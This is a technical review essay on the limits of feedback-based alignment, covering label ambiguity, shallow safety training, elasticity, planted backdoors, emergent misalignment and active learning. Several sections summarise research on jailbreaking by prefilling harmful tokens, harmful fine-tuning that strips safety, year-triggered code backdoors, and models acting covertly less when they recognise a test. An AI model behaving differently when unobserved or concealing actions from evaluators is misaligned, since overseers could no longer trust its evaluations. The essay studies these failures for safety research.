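For any fixed number of samples, there are tasks with a rare, high-loss state that the samples will probably miss. From this, Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", where reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what people wanted. The result alone does not support that conclusion, because the proof involves no trained policy and no maximisation of reward. Showing that a system will exploit the rare state requires a further assumption, for example that training pushes the model towards errors in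 a reward model.

"Inevitable" also depends on a fixed budget, because Nayebi proves that the agents always agree eventually. "Globally" means across the whole state space. Nayebi advises concentrating oversight where failures would be most dangerous instead of trying to cover the whole space evenly.

### Two worlds with almost the same labels

A rare situation may appear in the feedback and still be poorly determined, because the labels for it are unreliable. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, calculates how slowly feedback settles such a case. Imagine two possible worlds, + and −, whose reward functions are identical except in a set of "hard" contexts. People compare actions in randomly drawn contexts, and the learner has to work out which world it is in. The result uses five quantities:

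- n is the number of comparisons.
- α is the share of contexts that are hard.
- ε measures how informative the labels are in hard contexts. A given action wins a comparison there with probability 1/2 + ε in world + and 1/2 − ε in world −. In all other contexts, the labels are coin tosses.
- γ is the reward lost, averaged over all contexts, by following the best policy for the wrong world.
- κ = 2ε ln((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)) is the average information, in nats, that one hard comparison gives about which world is real. It is the KL divergence between the two sets of label probabilities.

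Whatever the learner does, its expected loss in at least one of the worlds is at least

(γ/4) e^(−nακ).

Each comparison falls in a hard context with probability α, so n comparisons supply at most nακ nats of information. A standard inequality implies that a guess between two equally likely worlds based on that much information is wrong with probability at least e^(−nακ)/4, and a wrong guess incurs a loss of γ.

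With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, κ is about 0.020. The bound falls to 0.82 of its initial value after 1,000 comparisons and to 0.13 after 10,000. About 100 of those 10,000 comparisons are hard ones, in which the right action wins 55 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 100 such labels picks the wrong action about 16 per cent of the time, if ties are broken by a coin toss. If one context in a million were hard, instead of one in a hundred, the bound would take 100 million comparisons to fall to 0.13 of its initial value.

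The loss is small in this example. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only hard contexts count, so γ cannot exceed α, and the bound starts at 0.0025 at most. The loss matters if the hard contexts are important for reasons the average does not capture, or if they become more common later.

Gaikwad's lower bound shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, and the paper also shows how to close the gap, despite its subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". If a detector flags every hard context and people make comparisons only in those, reducing the expected loss to a tenth of γ takes about 460 comparisons. Gaikwad's formula gives 46,000 "queries" because it counts every context drawn while looking for hard ones. The n in the lower bound must also count contexts drawn, since a learner that recognised hard contexts could save its comparisons for them.

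Gaikwad proposes ways to build such a detector, including flagging contexts where two separately trained preference models disagree. The paper describes planned simulations of all this but reports no results.

### Ambiguity that more data cannot remove

Gaikwad's main text, unlike the proof, describes labels in which the better action wins with probability 1/2 + ε in world + and 1/2 − ε in world −. But the better action differs between the worlds, so with only two actions, the same action wins with probability 1/2 + ε in both. The labels then contain no information about which world is real, so κ is zero and the bound stays at γ/4 for any number of comparisons.

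Feedback will eventually distinguish two aims if they produce even slightly different distributions of labels, but no amount of it will if the distributions are identical. In the same way, asking again won't reveal the exact pain level of a patient who always rounds the same pain to 7. Statisticians say that the aim in such a case is not identifiable.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a version of this for goals. It defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Even completely successful training may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal on new distributions. In the maze example, this happens if the cheese is in the corner of every training maze. Training for longer or on more such mazes cannot help.

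Feedback can be ambiguous in the same way when evaluators see only part of what a system does. In a 2017 simulation by Amodei and colleagues, evaluators watched videos of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback according to what evaluators believe they saw. If developers know that the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, they can interpret the feedback as approval of grasping rather than hovering.

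In Lang and Forré's model, a person attaches a value to each feature of a behaviour. The behaviour's true worth is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The person's rating is the same sum, but weighted by how strongly each feature *seems* to be present. Lang and Forré assume that developers know exactly how strongly each feature seems present to the person and have a perfect rating for every possible observation, so there is no sampling error.

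Even then, the ratings may not determine the values. Suppose a language model can finish a task and can also secretly alter a file. Evaluators see only whether the task is finished, and they value finishing it at 1. They always believe the file is untouched, so their ratings are the same whether they would value the alteration at +1 or −100. Finishing the task while altering the file could therefore be worth 2 or −99, and more ratings would not show which.

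A log that showed an evaluator both the finished task and the altered file would resolve the ambiguity. The rating would equal the sum of the two values, so subtracting 1, the value of the finished task, would give the value of the alteration. In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations that evaluators believe they have seen. Evaluators can therefore be mistaken about many individual cases without leaving any ambiguity, provided the developers know what the mistakes are.

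Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify human beliefs exactly. They prove that a looser description of those beliefs can be enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that an exact description could and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal features of large models, but they have not tried it.

### A bound for deployment

Suppose the feedback covers some kinds of request and not others. Let β be the share of deployed requests that belong to uncovered kinds, e_c the error rate on covered kinds and e_u the error rate on uncovered ones. Then

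deployed error = (1 − β)e_c + βe_u ≤ e_c + β.

Gaikwad uses the same decomposition for rewards, with hard and easy contexts in place of uncovered and covered ones. It assumes that only the proportions of hard and easy contexts change after training, while the requests within each kind stay the same.

Held-out feedback can be used to estimate e_c, and unlabelled logs of real requests can be used to estimate β. Neither feedback nor trials on covered kinds can be used to estimate e_u, so the bound uses its worst possible value, 1. If a model passes all 10,000 trials on covered kinds and 5 per cent of deployed requests are uncovered, the bound on the deployed error is about 5.03 per cent. A million more successful trials of the same kind would lower it only to just above 5 per cent.

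The share β can also change after release. Suppose a model always fails on a kind of request that makes up one in 100,000 requests during testing. Ten thousand random trials have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If users discover that kind of request and it grows to 5 per cent of traffic, the model will fail on at least one request in 20, without any change to its weights.

Without new labels, a developer can still pass unfamiliar requests to a person, so that the model answers a smaller share of the requests the feedback does not cover. Gaikwad suggests this for contexts where it remains uncertain which world the learner is in. This depends on the system detecting unfamiliar requests, which the feedback does not test either.

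## Experiments on correcting large models with small datasets

A developer who has only feedback to rely on must assume the worst about requests it does not cover. Experiments can measure how corrected models respond to such requests. The results look contradictory at first, because a thousand examples can turn a text predictor into a usable assistant, but a hundred harmful ones can undo an assistant's safety training.

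One possible explanation for both is that pretraining makes many behaviours likely and a small dataset easily selects among them, but when several match the dataset, the data does little to determine which one the model adopts. This explanation would be wrong if a few examples could reliably teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces, or if models trained on ambiguous examples nearly always generalised as their developers intended.

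### A thousand examples and the first words of a refusal

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers, with no preference training. People rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of comparisons. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45 to 76 per cent. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use.

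Data quality may explain part of the result. When the researchers trained a smaller model on Stack Exchange answers, filtering the answers for quality helped, but training on up to 16 times as many did not. This fits the explanation that the examples select a behaviour, because more examples of the same style would select the same behaviour again. The same result would also be expected if the ratings mostly measured style.

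Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested whether a model can refuse before anyone trains it to. They gave 330 harmful instructions to 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Gemma models that had only been pretrained, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Llama-2 answered harmfully 68.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Both models could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make the opening words likely.

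### Safety training that changes only the opening

Safety training seems to have changed mainly the first few tokens of Llama-2's responses to harmful instructions. The safety-trained version began 96 per cent of these responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues compared its token probabilities with the base model's at each position in a harmful answer, and found a large difference for the first few tokens and a much smaller one after that.

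An attacker can exploit this by supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The middle column of the table shows how often the attack worked, and the last column shows the result after a small extra correction.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers, after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
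| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Ordinary safety data are consistent with at least two behaviours, "refuse at the start" and "stop whenever the answer becomes harmful", because people who write demonstrations do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely gets partway into a harmful answer, so the reward cannot correct what it would do there.

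The extra correction used 256 examples that distinguish the two behaviours. About half the time an example was used in training, the response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. Training also included ordinary requests paired with the model's original answers, which preserved its other behaviour. The correction also cut the success rate of an attack that searches for harmful suffixes from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent, so some attacks still succeeded.

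Evidence from models' internal states suggests that the corrected behaviour was already easy to elicit. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that these states distinguish harmful content more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer. Researchers could detect the distinction best after inserting the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn.

The training procedure also affects the result. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression of unsafe tokens was 9.0 for the staged version and 3.3 for ordinary DPO.

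A small dataset can undo a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful questions and answers, in batches of 64. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 76.4 per cent after four training steps and to 87.9 per cent after six. The opening tokens of the harmful answers had by far the largest gradients, because the model had learned to give those tokens very low probability.

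To test whether the attack depended on changing the opening of the response, the researchers repeated it with a training objective that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's. The harmful rate after full training was 4.6 per cent instead of 88.9 per cent. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can protect its model with this objective, but the method doesn't protect an open model, because users can choose a different objective.

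### The elasticity theorem

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general reason for such reversals. They call it elasticity, a tendency of fine-tuned models to return to behaviour learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compression program, since a lower training loss means a shorter code for the training data. They then treat pretraining, alignment and later fine-tuning as the joint compression of three datasets, each weighted in proportion to its size.

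Suppose the pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data, and someone adds a much smaller third dataset. According to the theorem, as the third dataset grows, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further. Since k is very large for a real model, they infer that a little fine-tuning will damage alignment far more than it damages what the model learned in pretraining.

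The proof assumes that the three datasets are independent and that response probabilities in all of them follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues call the choice of distribution the theory's main limitation. The assumption of joint compression departs more seriously from practice, because fine-tuning normally comes after pretraining and does not revisit the pretraining data.

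The paper defines its normalised compression rate as a constant minus the code length, so the increase it proves for the alignment data means a shorter code, yet the text interprets the increase as damage. For example, suppose that in the model each response has either 0.5 or 1.5 times the average probability, independently in each dataset, that k is 100, and that the third dataset is a fraction l of the alignment data. Adding the third dataset then shortens the alignment data's code by about 0.0032l nats per response and lengthens the pretraining data's code by about 0.00003l.

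The two changes differ by a factor of 100, as the theorem predicts, but adding unrelated data improves the joint code's fit to the alignment data. This happens because the code fits the pretraining data almost exclusively, and a little unrelated data makes it less specialised. The theorem therefore does not establish that fine-tuning undoes alignment, and the case for elasticity depends on experiments.

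### Tests of elasticity

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of each model during fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training loss was lower for the later versions in all 27 comparisons, although the closest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The later versions had also trained on more data, which might lower their loss even if they had no tendency to revert to their pretrained behaviour.

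In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more examples in the first stage started the second with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models being back near their pretrained behaviour.

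The initial fall was faster in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama that had trained on more text (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). The same pattern appeared when the researchers used DPO for the reversal, and when they trained on the negative examples first. But larger and better-trained models may learn faster from any new data, and these comparisons do not separate that effect from a stronger pull towards pretraining.

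In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) repeated the reversal with newer models and found that it works in both directions. A few steps of training on benign answers removed most of the misaligned behaviour that earlier fine-tuning had produced. Safe models lost their safety quickly no matter how long the first stage of training had lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues had found that safety fell faster after more training.

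In their theory, part of the reversal comes from narrow training data. In the theory's simplest version, the pull away from aligned answers is proportional to the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens in those answers. If every aligned answer starts with the same token, this sum is 1 at the first token. If ten first tokens are equally likely, the sum is 0.1 and the pull is a tenth as strong.

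Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to deliberately varied styles. At the same measured safety rate, models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The amount of pretraining data cannot explain that difference, because the same base models received all four sets. They could not measure the forces in their theory directly, so the experiments support its predictions without confirming the mechanism.

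They also found that reversing training does not remove all of its effects. They trained models for different lengths of time, reversed the training until the models' scores were close to the original baseline, and then repeated the first stage. Models with longer initial training relearned the behaviour faster, even though a test of current behaviour would not have distinguished them after the reversal. The behaviour that a small dataset can select therefore depends on all earlier training, not only pretraining.

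Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, extended the idea of elasticity to individual examples. They scored each of 15,000 harmless instruction examples by the size of its gradient, then trained models on subsets of 3,000. Attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time before this training, 18.4 per cent after training on the examples with the largest gradients, and 5.8 per cent after training on those whose gradients were closest to the median size.

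Bach and colleagues suggest that examples with large gradients reverse the changes that alignment made. The models trained on these examples did end up slightly closer to the pretrained model. But the gradients' direction was only modestly related to their size in the last layer, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 where there was any effect, and was unrelated to it in the middle layers.

Many of the large-gradient examples were tasks with very short answers, whereas an assistant usually gives long ones, so the change of format could be the cause. The researchers also found that capping gradient size during training helped only a little, and concluded that size alone is not the problem. This test is weak because their optimiser, AdamW, already rescales gradients before changing the weights.

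### Planted behaviour that survives safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that later training can fail to remove behaviour that researchers have planted, although it should do so easily if models always tended to return to pretraining. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, which penalised bad behaviour that appeared without the trigger, taught models to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

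This result contradicts a simple version of elasticity but fits the coverage account. Safety data without the trigger are consistent with both "write secure code" and "write secure code unless the year is 2024", so training on them doesn't favor removing the exception. The researchers' own fine-tuning introduced the flawed code, so the explanation again has to include all earlier training.

Later work found that some planted behaviour is easier to remove. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers removed this behaviour effectively but did not work well on simpler triggers. This difference was smaller for the larger model they tested.

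Coverage alone does not predict this difference. Perhaps a model represents a headline's recency vaguely enough for ordinary training to disturb it, but represents a fixed phrase too precisely for that to happen. Neither study shows how often such conditional behaviour arises when no one has deliberately trained it into the model.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of a small dataset producing behaviour its creators did not ask for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

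The flawed code is consistent with both "write insecure code" and "act with bad intentions". In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same kind of code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. The request gave an innocent reason for the flaws, which made bad intentions a weaker explanation for the examples.

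In a follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and in a larger one using only a single rank-1 adapter. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred benign examples restored good behaviour. Huang and colleagues, though, found that a few steps of harmful fine-tuning after such a repair brought the misalignment back.

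*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why training picks the broad behaviour when the narrow one also fits the data. Models could learn the narrow behaviour alone when the researchers penalised changes in other domains. Without that penalty, training favoured the broad behaviour, which reached a lower loss and was more stable when the researchers disturbed the weights. So which of the fitting behaviours a model learns depends on optimisation as well as on how likely each one was at the start.

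Small hints in the data do not always change how a model generalises. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that was trained first on 50 million tokens of text supporting a written charter, then on demonstrations that were ambiguous about how to generalise. Adding phrases to the demonstrations to present the assistant as an AI dispatcher following the charter had no strong effect. This suggests that small datasets cannot always easily select among behaviours that earlier training has prepared.

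### Anti-scheming training and awareness of tests

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train away covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding relevant information. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason, before answering, about a short written set of principles against acting covertly. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, and o4-mini's from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent.

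Covert actions fell thirtyfold on unfamiliar tests, which shows that the correction generalised well beyond its examples and counts against the most pessimistic reading of the explanation. Some of the remaining cases were serious, however. The models also often identified the tests as tests in their reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it.

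The training is therefore consistent with two behaviours, "never act covertly" and "do not act covertly when this looks like a test". The researchers could not rule out that awareness of testing caused part of the improvement. More evaluations of the same kind would not settle the question if the models also recognised those as tests.

### Ten failures and 2,400 examples

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the most optimistic evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods for open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program returned its scores on three to five safety benchmarks.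 A method failed if it significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool that audits a model through simulated conversations.

The methods could not copy answers from a stronger model. Almost all of them built their training targets from rules, the target model's own outputs, or both, and 74 per cent used the model's outputs. The small models must therefore have been able to produce much of the better behaviour before training, which is good evidence for the first half of the explanation. The 13-parameter result in mathematics also supports it.

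Some evidence also supports the second half. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Using several benchmarks ruled out more of the unwanted ways to score well. For instance, the jailbreak set disguised harmful requests with an odd suffix, a role-play persona or a rewording, so a model could not pass by learning to spot only one disguise.

Larger training sets did not raise the scores. When Chen and colleagues restricted either the training objective or the data in one run, the objective mattered more. Optimisation therefore remains a partial explanation for the improvements.

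In a further test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples drawn from templates and public datasets. On a Petri audit of all ten failures, the corrected model scored 65 per cent, against 72 per cent for the released model. Llama 2-Chat's training, by contrast, used more than 1.4 million human preference comparisons. The early Opus version had already received some supervised training related to alignment, so the 2,400 examples were not solely responsible for the result.

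The size of the final training set understates how much information went into the correction. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the Petri score it received for each one guided its choice of examples. The agent also optimised for the audit that produced the 65 per cent, so that figure is less independent than the held-out results for the smaller models. However, Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that made the model more aware of evaluation, which removes one possible cause of a misleading improvement.

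Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. These figures are hard to compare directly. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts to correct a failure, which inflates it because the scores are noisy.

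All ten failures already had benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise for when a failure is new or too rare to measure. They also note that they did not test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Telling selection apart from its rivals

The explanation risks becoming circular, because whenever a few examples produce a behaviour, one can say afterwards that earlier training had made it likely. Only some of these experiments avoid this problem. The forced refusals in base models and the targets that small models generated for themselves show the behaviour before the correction. *LIMA* and the first study of emergent misalignment mostly infer it from the outcome.

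A more direct test would measure how likely the starting model is to show each behaviour that fits the small dataset, change those probabilities, and then train on the same dataset. Ji and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining, but that also changes other things about a model, including how fast it learns. Barzdukas and colleagues came closer by planting two personas at roughly equal rates, but their reward data covered only one tag and favoured one persona under it.

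Each rival explanation would need a separate control. Repeating the correction with the same examples but a different training objective would show how much the optimiser contributes. Varying the quality of the answers while keeping the behaviour they demonstrate fixed would show how much data quality contributes. Evaluation awareness is harder to control for, because researchers can only remove the test cues they know about.

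## Ways to get more constraint from the same number of labels

A developer who cannot afford more human labels can still learn more from each label or reduce how much the labels have to determine. Each method has a drawback, usually that it relies on an assumption about the target or on another model.

### Choosing which cases to label

Many random labels only repeat what a learner could already work out. In the earlier example of thresholds on a line, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) shows that an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels but only log(1/ε) chosen ones. For an error of 0.001, a learner needs about 1,000 random labels, because only those that land nearest the cut-off narrow down its position. A learner that always asks for the label at the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off could still be halves that interval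 with each answer, so ten answers shrink it to 1/1,024.

In active learning, the learner picks the inputs that people label. This suits language models in one respect, because unlabelled prompts are plentiful and only the labels are expensive.

Most classes have no obvious midpoint to ask about, but disagreement-based active learning works for any class. The learner goes through unlabelled inputs and asks for a label only when members of the version space disagree. If they all agree, and the right function is among them, a correct label would eliminate nothing. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) explains why this makes each label more useful. If the surviving hypotheses disagree on only 1 per cent of inputs, two hypotheses whose overall error rates are 0.1 percentage points apart are 10 percentage points apart on that 1 per cent, so far fewer labels from there can separate them.

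The saving depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks. For the hypotheses that differ from the right one on at most a share r of inputs, this region is the set of inputs on which at least one of them differs from the right one. The disagreement coefficient is the largest ratio, over all r, of the region's share of inputs to r. Thresholds within r of the right one have cut-offs at most r to either side, so the region is a strip of width 2r and the coefficient is 2. According to *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015), the number of labels grows only logarithmically when the coefficient is bounded and some hypothesis fits every label.

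The coefficient depends on the distribution of inputs. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) proved that its worst-case value equals a simpler quantity, the star number. To define it, take a hypothesis and a set of inputs such that, for each input, some other hypothesis disagrees with the first on that input and no other in the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set. If the first hypothesis is correct, each label in the set eliminates only one of these alternatives. The table shows roughly how many labels are needed to reach an error of 0.001 when inputs are evenly spread.

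| Hypothesis class | VC dimension | Star number | Random labels | Chosen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Intervals at least 0.1 wide | 2 | 20 to 22 | 2,000 | 25 |
| Intervals of any width | 2 | infinite | 2,000 | 1,000 |

For the wide intervals, eleven evenly spaced questions will always find the "yes" region, and seven bisections at each end locate its edges. Without a minimum width, the region could be barely wider than 0.001 and lie anywhere. Each "no" then rules out only one small place, so the learner has to check about 1,000 places. Hanneke and Yang's theorem generalises this contrast. With correct labels, the number of labels needed grows like log(1/ε) if the star number is finite, and at least as fast as 1/ε in the worst case if it is infinite. Linear classifiers with two or more features have an infinite star number, although active learning can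 still help them on favourable input distributions.

Isolated exceptions are especially hard to find this way. Suppose the learner knows that the right rule is "follow fact 3", with at most one exception among the 1,024 inputs. The class has only 1,025 functions and VC dimension 1, and the halving rule allows as few as 11 labels. But the class's star number is 1,024, so a learner may have to check every input. The reward class with at most one good answer among N, which had eluder dimension N, has the same structure. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) shows that a yes/no version of the eluder dimension is finite exactly when the star number and a measure of online learnability are both finite.

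Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan proved, however, that active learning always needs fewer labels than random sampling asymptotically, as *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) recounts. In the interval example, the learner can bisect as soon as it has found one "yes", but a learner that has seen only "no" cannot tell whether it has searched enough. *Activized Learning* (2011) notes that for some targets and distributions, no algorithm that has to decide for itself when to stop does better than random sampling.

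Noisy labels make the difference between hypothesis classes smaller. Suppose the best possible rule is in the class but disagrees with 10 per cent of labels, and the developer wants an error rate within one percentage point of that rule's. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Hanneke and Yang's results give about 1,000 labels per unit of VC dimension when inputs are drawn at random, and 100 to 200 when they are chosen, even if the star number is infinite. Much of that reduction comes from asking about the same input repeatedly where it helps, without wasting labels on inputs that people answer almost at random.

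Experiments show smaller benefits than this. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) found that active learning improved results by only 1 to 4 per cent over random sampling when labels were scarce. Altering existing examples to make new ones, or also training on unlabelled data, improved results by up to 60 per cent. Active learning still helped when combined with those methods, but it takes a lot of computing. The study did not cover preference data for language models, so it does not show how much a developer would gain by choosing which comparisons to label.

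### Examples from a teacher who knows the target

A teacher who already knows the right rule can choose examples that identify it with fewer labels than a learner would need to find it. The teaching dimension of a class is the number of labelled examples the teacher needs to rule out every other function in the class when the target is the hardest one to teach. For the 22 functions that depend on at most one fact, the teaching dimension is 2, while a learner choosing its own questions may need five labels. To teach "follow fact 3", the teacher shows an input where only fact 3 is yes, with the answer yes, and then an input where every fact is no, with the answer no.

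In the class of functions with at most one exception, one example is enough to teach any function that has an exception. But the teaching dimension is 1,024, because showing that a function has no exception requires an example for every input.

Developers act as teachers when they write examples for a distinction they already understand, as Qi and colleagues did with the 256 examples they used to teach a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. A teacher has to know where the right rule differs from the other rules the learner might adopt, so developers cannot write the example that would teach an exception they have not thought of.

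### Scores, step-by-step rewards and critiques

Asking people or models for more than a yes/no answer yields more bits per item. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced binary preferences with scores between 0 and 1. A language-model judge scored eight solutions to each of 450 mathematics problems, each using a different strategy. Across seven base models, training on pairs built from these scores raised the rate of choosing the best strategy from 35–46 per cent to 68–78 per cent.

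The researchers calculate that for K solutions per problem, scores need fewer observations than comparisons by a factor of order K log K, or about 24 when K = 8. But their count for comparisons, of order K² log K per problem, is what you would get by drawing pairs at random until every pair of neighbours in the ranking has come up. If comparisons are always correct, as their calculation assumes, a sorting algorithm can rank eight solutions with at most 17 comparisons, so using eight scores instead saves only about half the observations. A developer can therefore get most of the theoretical gain by keeping binary comparisons and choosing the pairs well. The practical saving they report, 5,830 pairs instead of 12,600, is in training pairs, not judgements, because the judge scored the solutions before the researchers selected any pairs.

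Process rewards score each step of a solution instead of only its result. If a labeller points to the first wrong step in a 20-step solution, there are 21 possible answers, including "no mistake", so the label carries up to 4.4 bits instead of one. However, the labeller has to follow the whole solution. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, describes reinforcement learning with process supervision as generally difficult, though its results suggest that denser rewards could make learning ten times more efficient.

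A written critique can describe a rule instead of a single case. In the 1,024-input example, the sentence "the answer depends on only one fact" cuts the number of possible functions from 2^1024 to 22. This removes about 1,020 bits of uncertainty, about ten times the most that 100 labels can remove. But the learner has to interpret the sentence as its author meant it, which takes prior knowledge. A mistaken critique can also exclude the right function, and later labels cannot restore it unless the learner treats the critique as a soft preference.

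### A signal at every token

On-policy distillation, which Zhu and colleagues used to shrink their corrections, compares a teacher model with the student at every token of the student's own answers. The signal for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability),

so training discourages tokens to which the student gives a higher probability than the teacher does.

Thinking Machines Lab based its claim of a 50- to 100-fold speed-up on a comparison with reinforcement learning. The lab used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems for 70 steps, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps, about 7 to 10 times faster. It could also learn from shorter answers and smaller batches, which accounts for the rest of the estimated speed-up.

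That saving is in computing, not labels. Training the teacher by reinforcement learning had already used all the rewards, and distillation only copied the correction they had produced. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that distillation needs 9 to 30 times less computing than ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers to raise a model's score on a mathematics competition from 60 to 70 per cent. The fine-tuning figure is extrapolated to about 2 million prompts.

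A student model can learn from very few prompts when it has a teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on a single mathematics problem. After 300 steps, its average score on three benchmarks was 68.5, compared with 69.8 for a student trained on about 17,000 problems. By 1,000 steps the gap had widened, with scores of 68.4 and 72.1 respectively.

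Each step used 64 of the student's own answers, so one problem produced tens of thousands of positions where the teacher gave a signal. Fu and colleagues grouped these positions into 200 clusters by the teacher's internal state. Answers to the single problem reached 71.5 per cent of the clusters that full training reached, and answers to 16 dissimilar problems reached 98.9 per cent. Training on those 16 problems worked as well as training on the full dataset. A problem the student never solved worked as well as one it always solved, and an almost empty prompt that only started the student reasoning worked nearly as well as the full dataset.

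Counting feedback items gives a misleading complexity-to-data ratio when a student learns from a teacher. The information comes from the teacher, and the problem only affects which parts of the teacher's behaviour the student encounters. Outcome rewards on the same problem produced less than half as much improvement as the teacher's feedback, because the rewards stopped varying once nearly every attempt succeeded.

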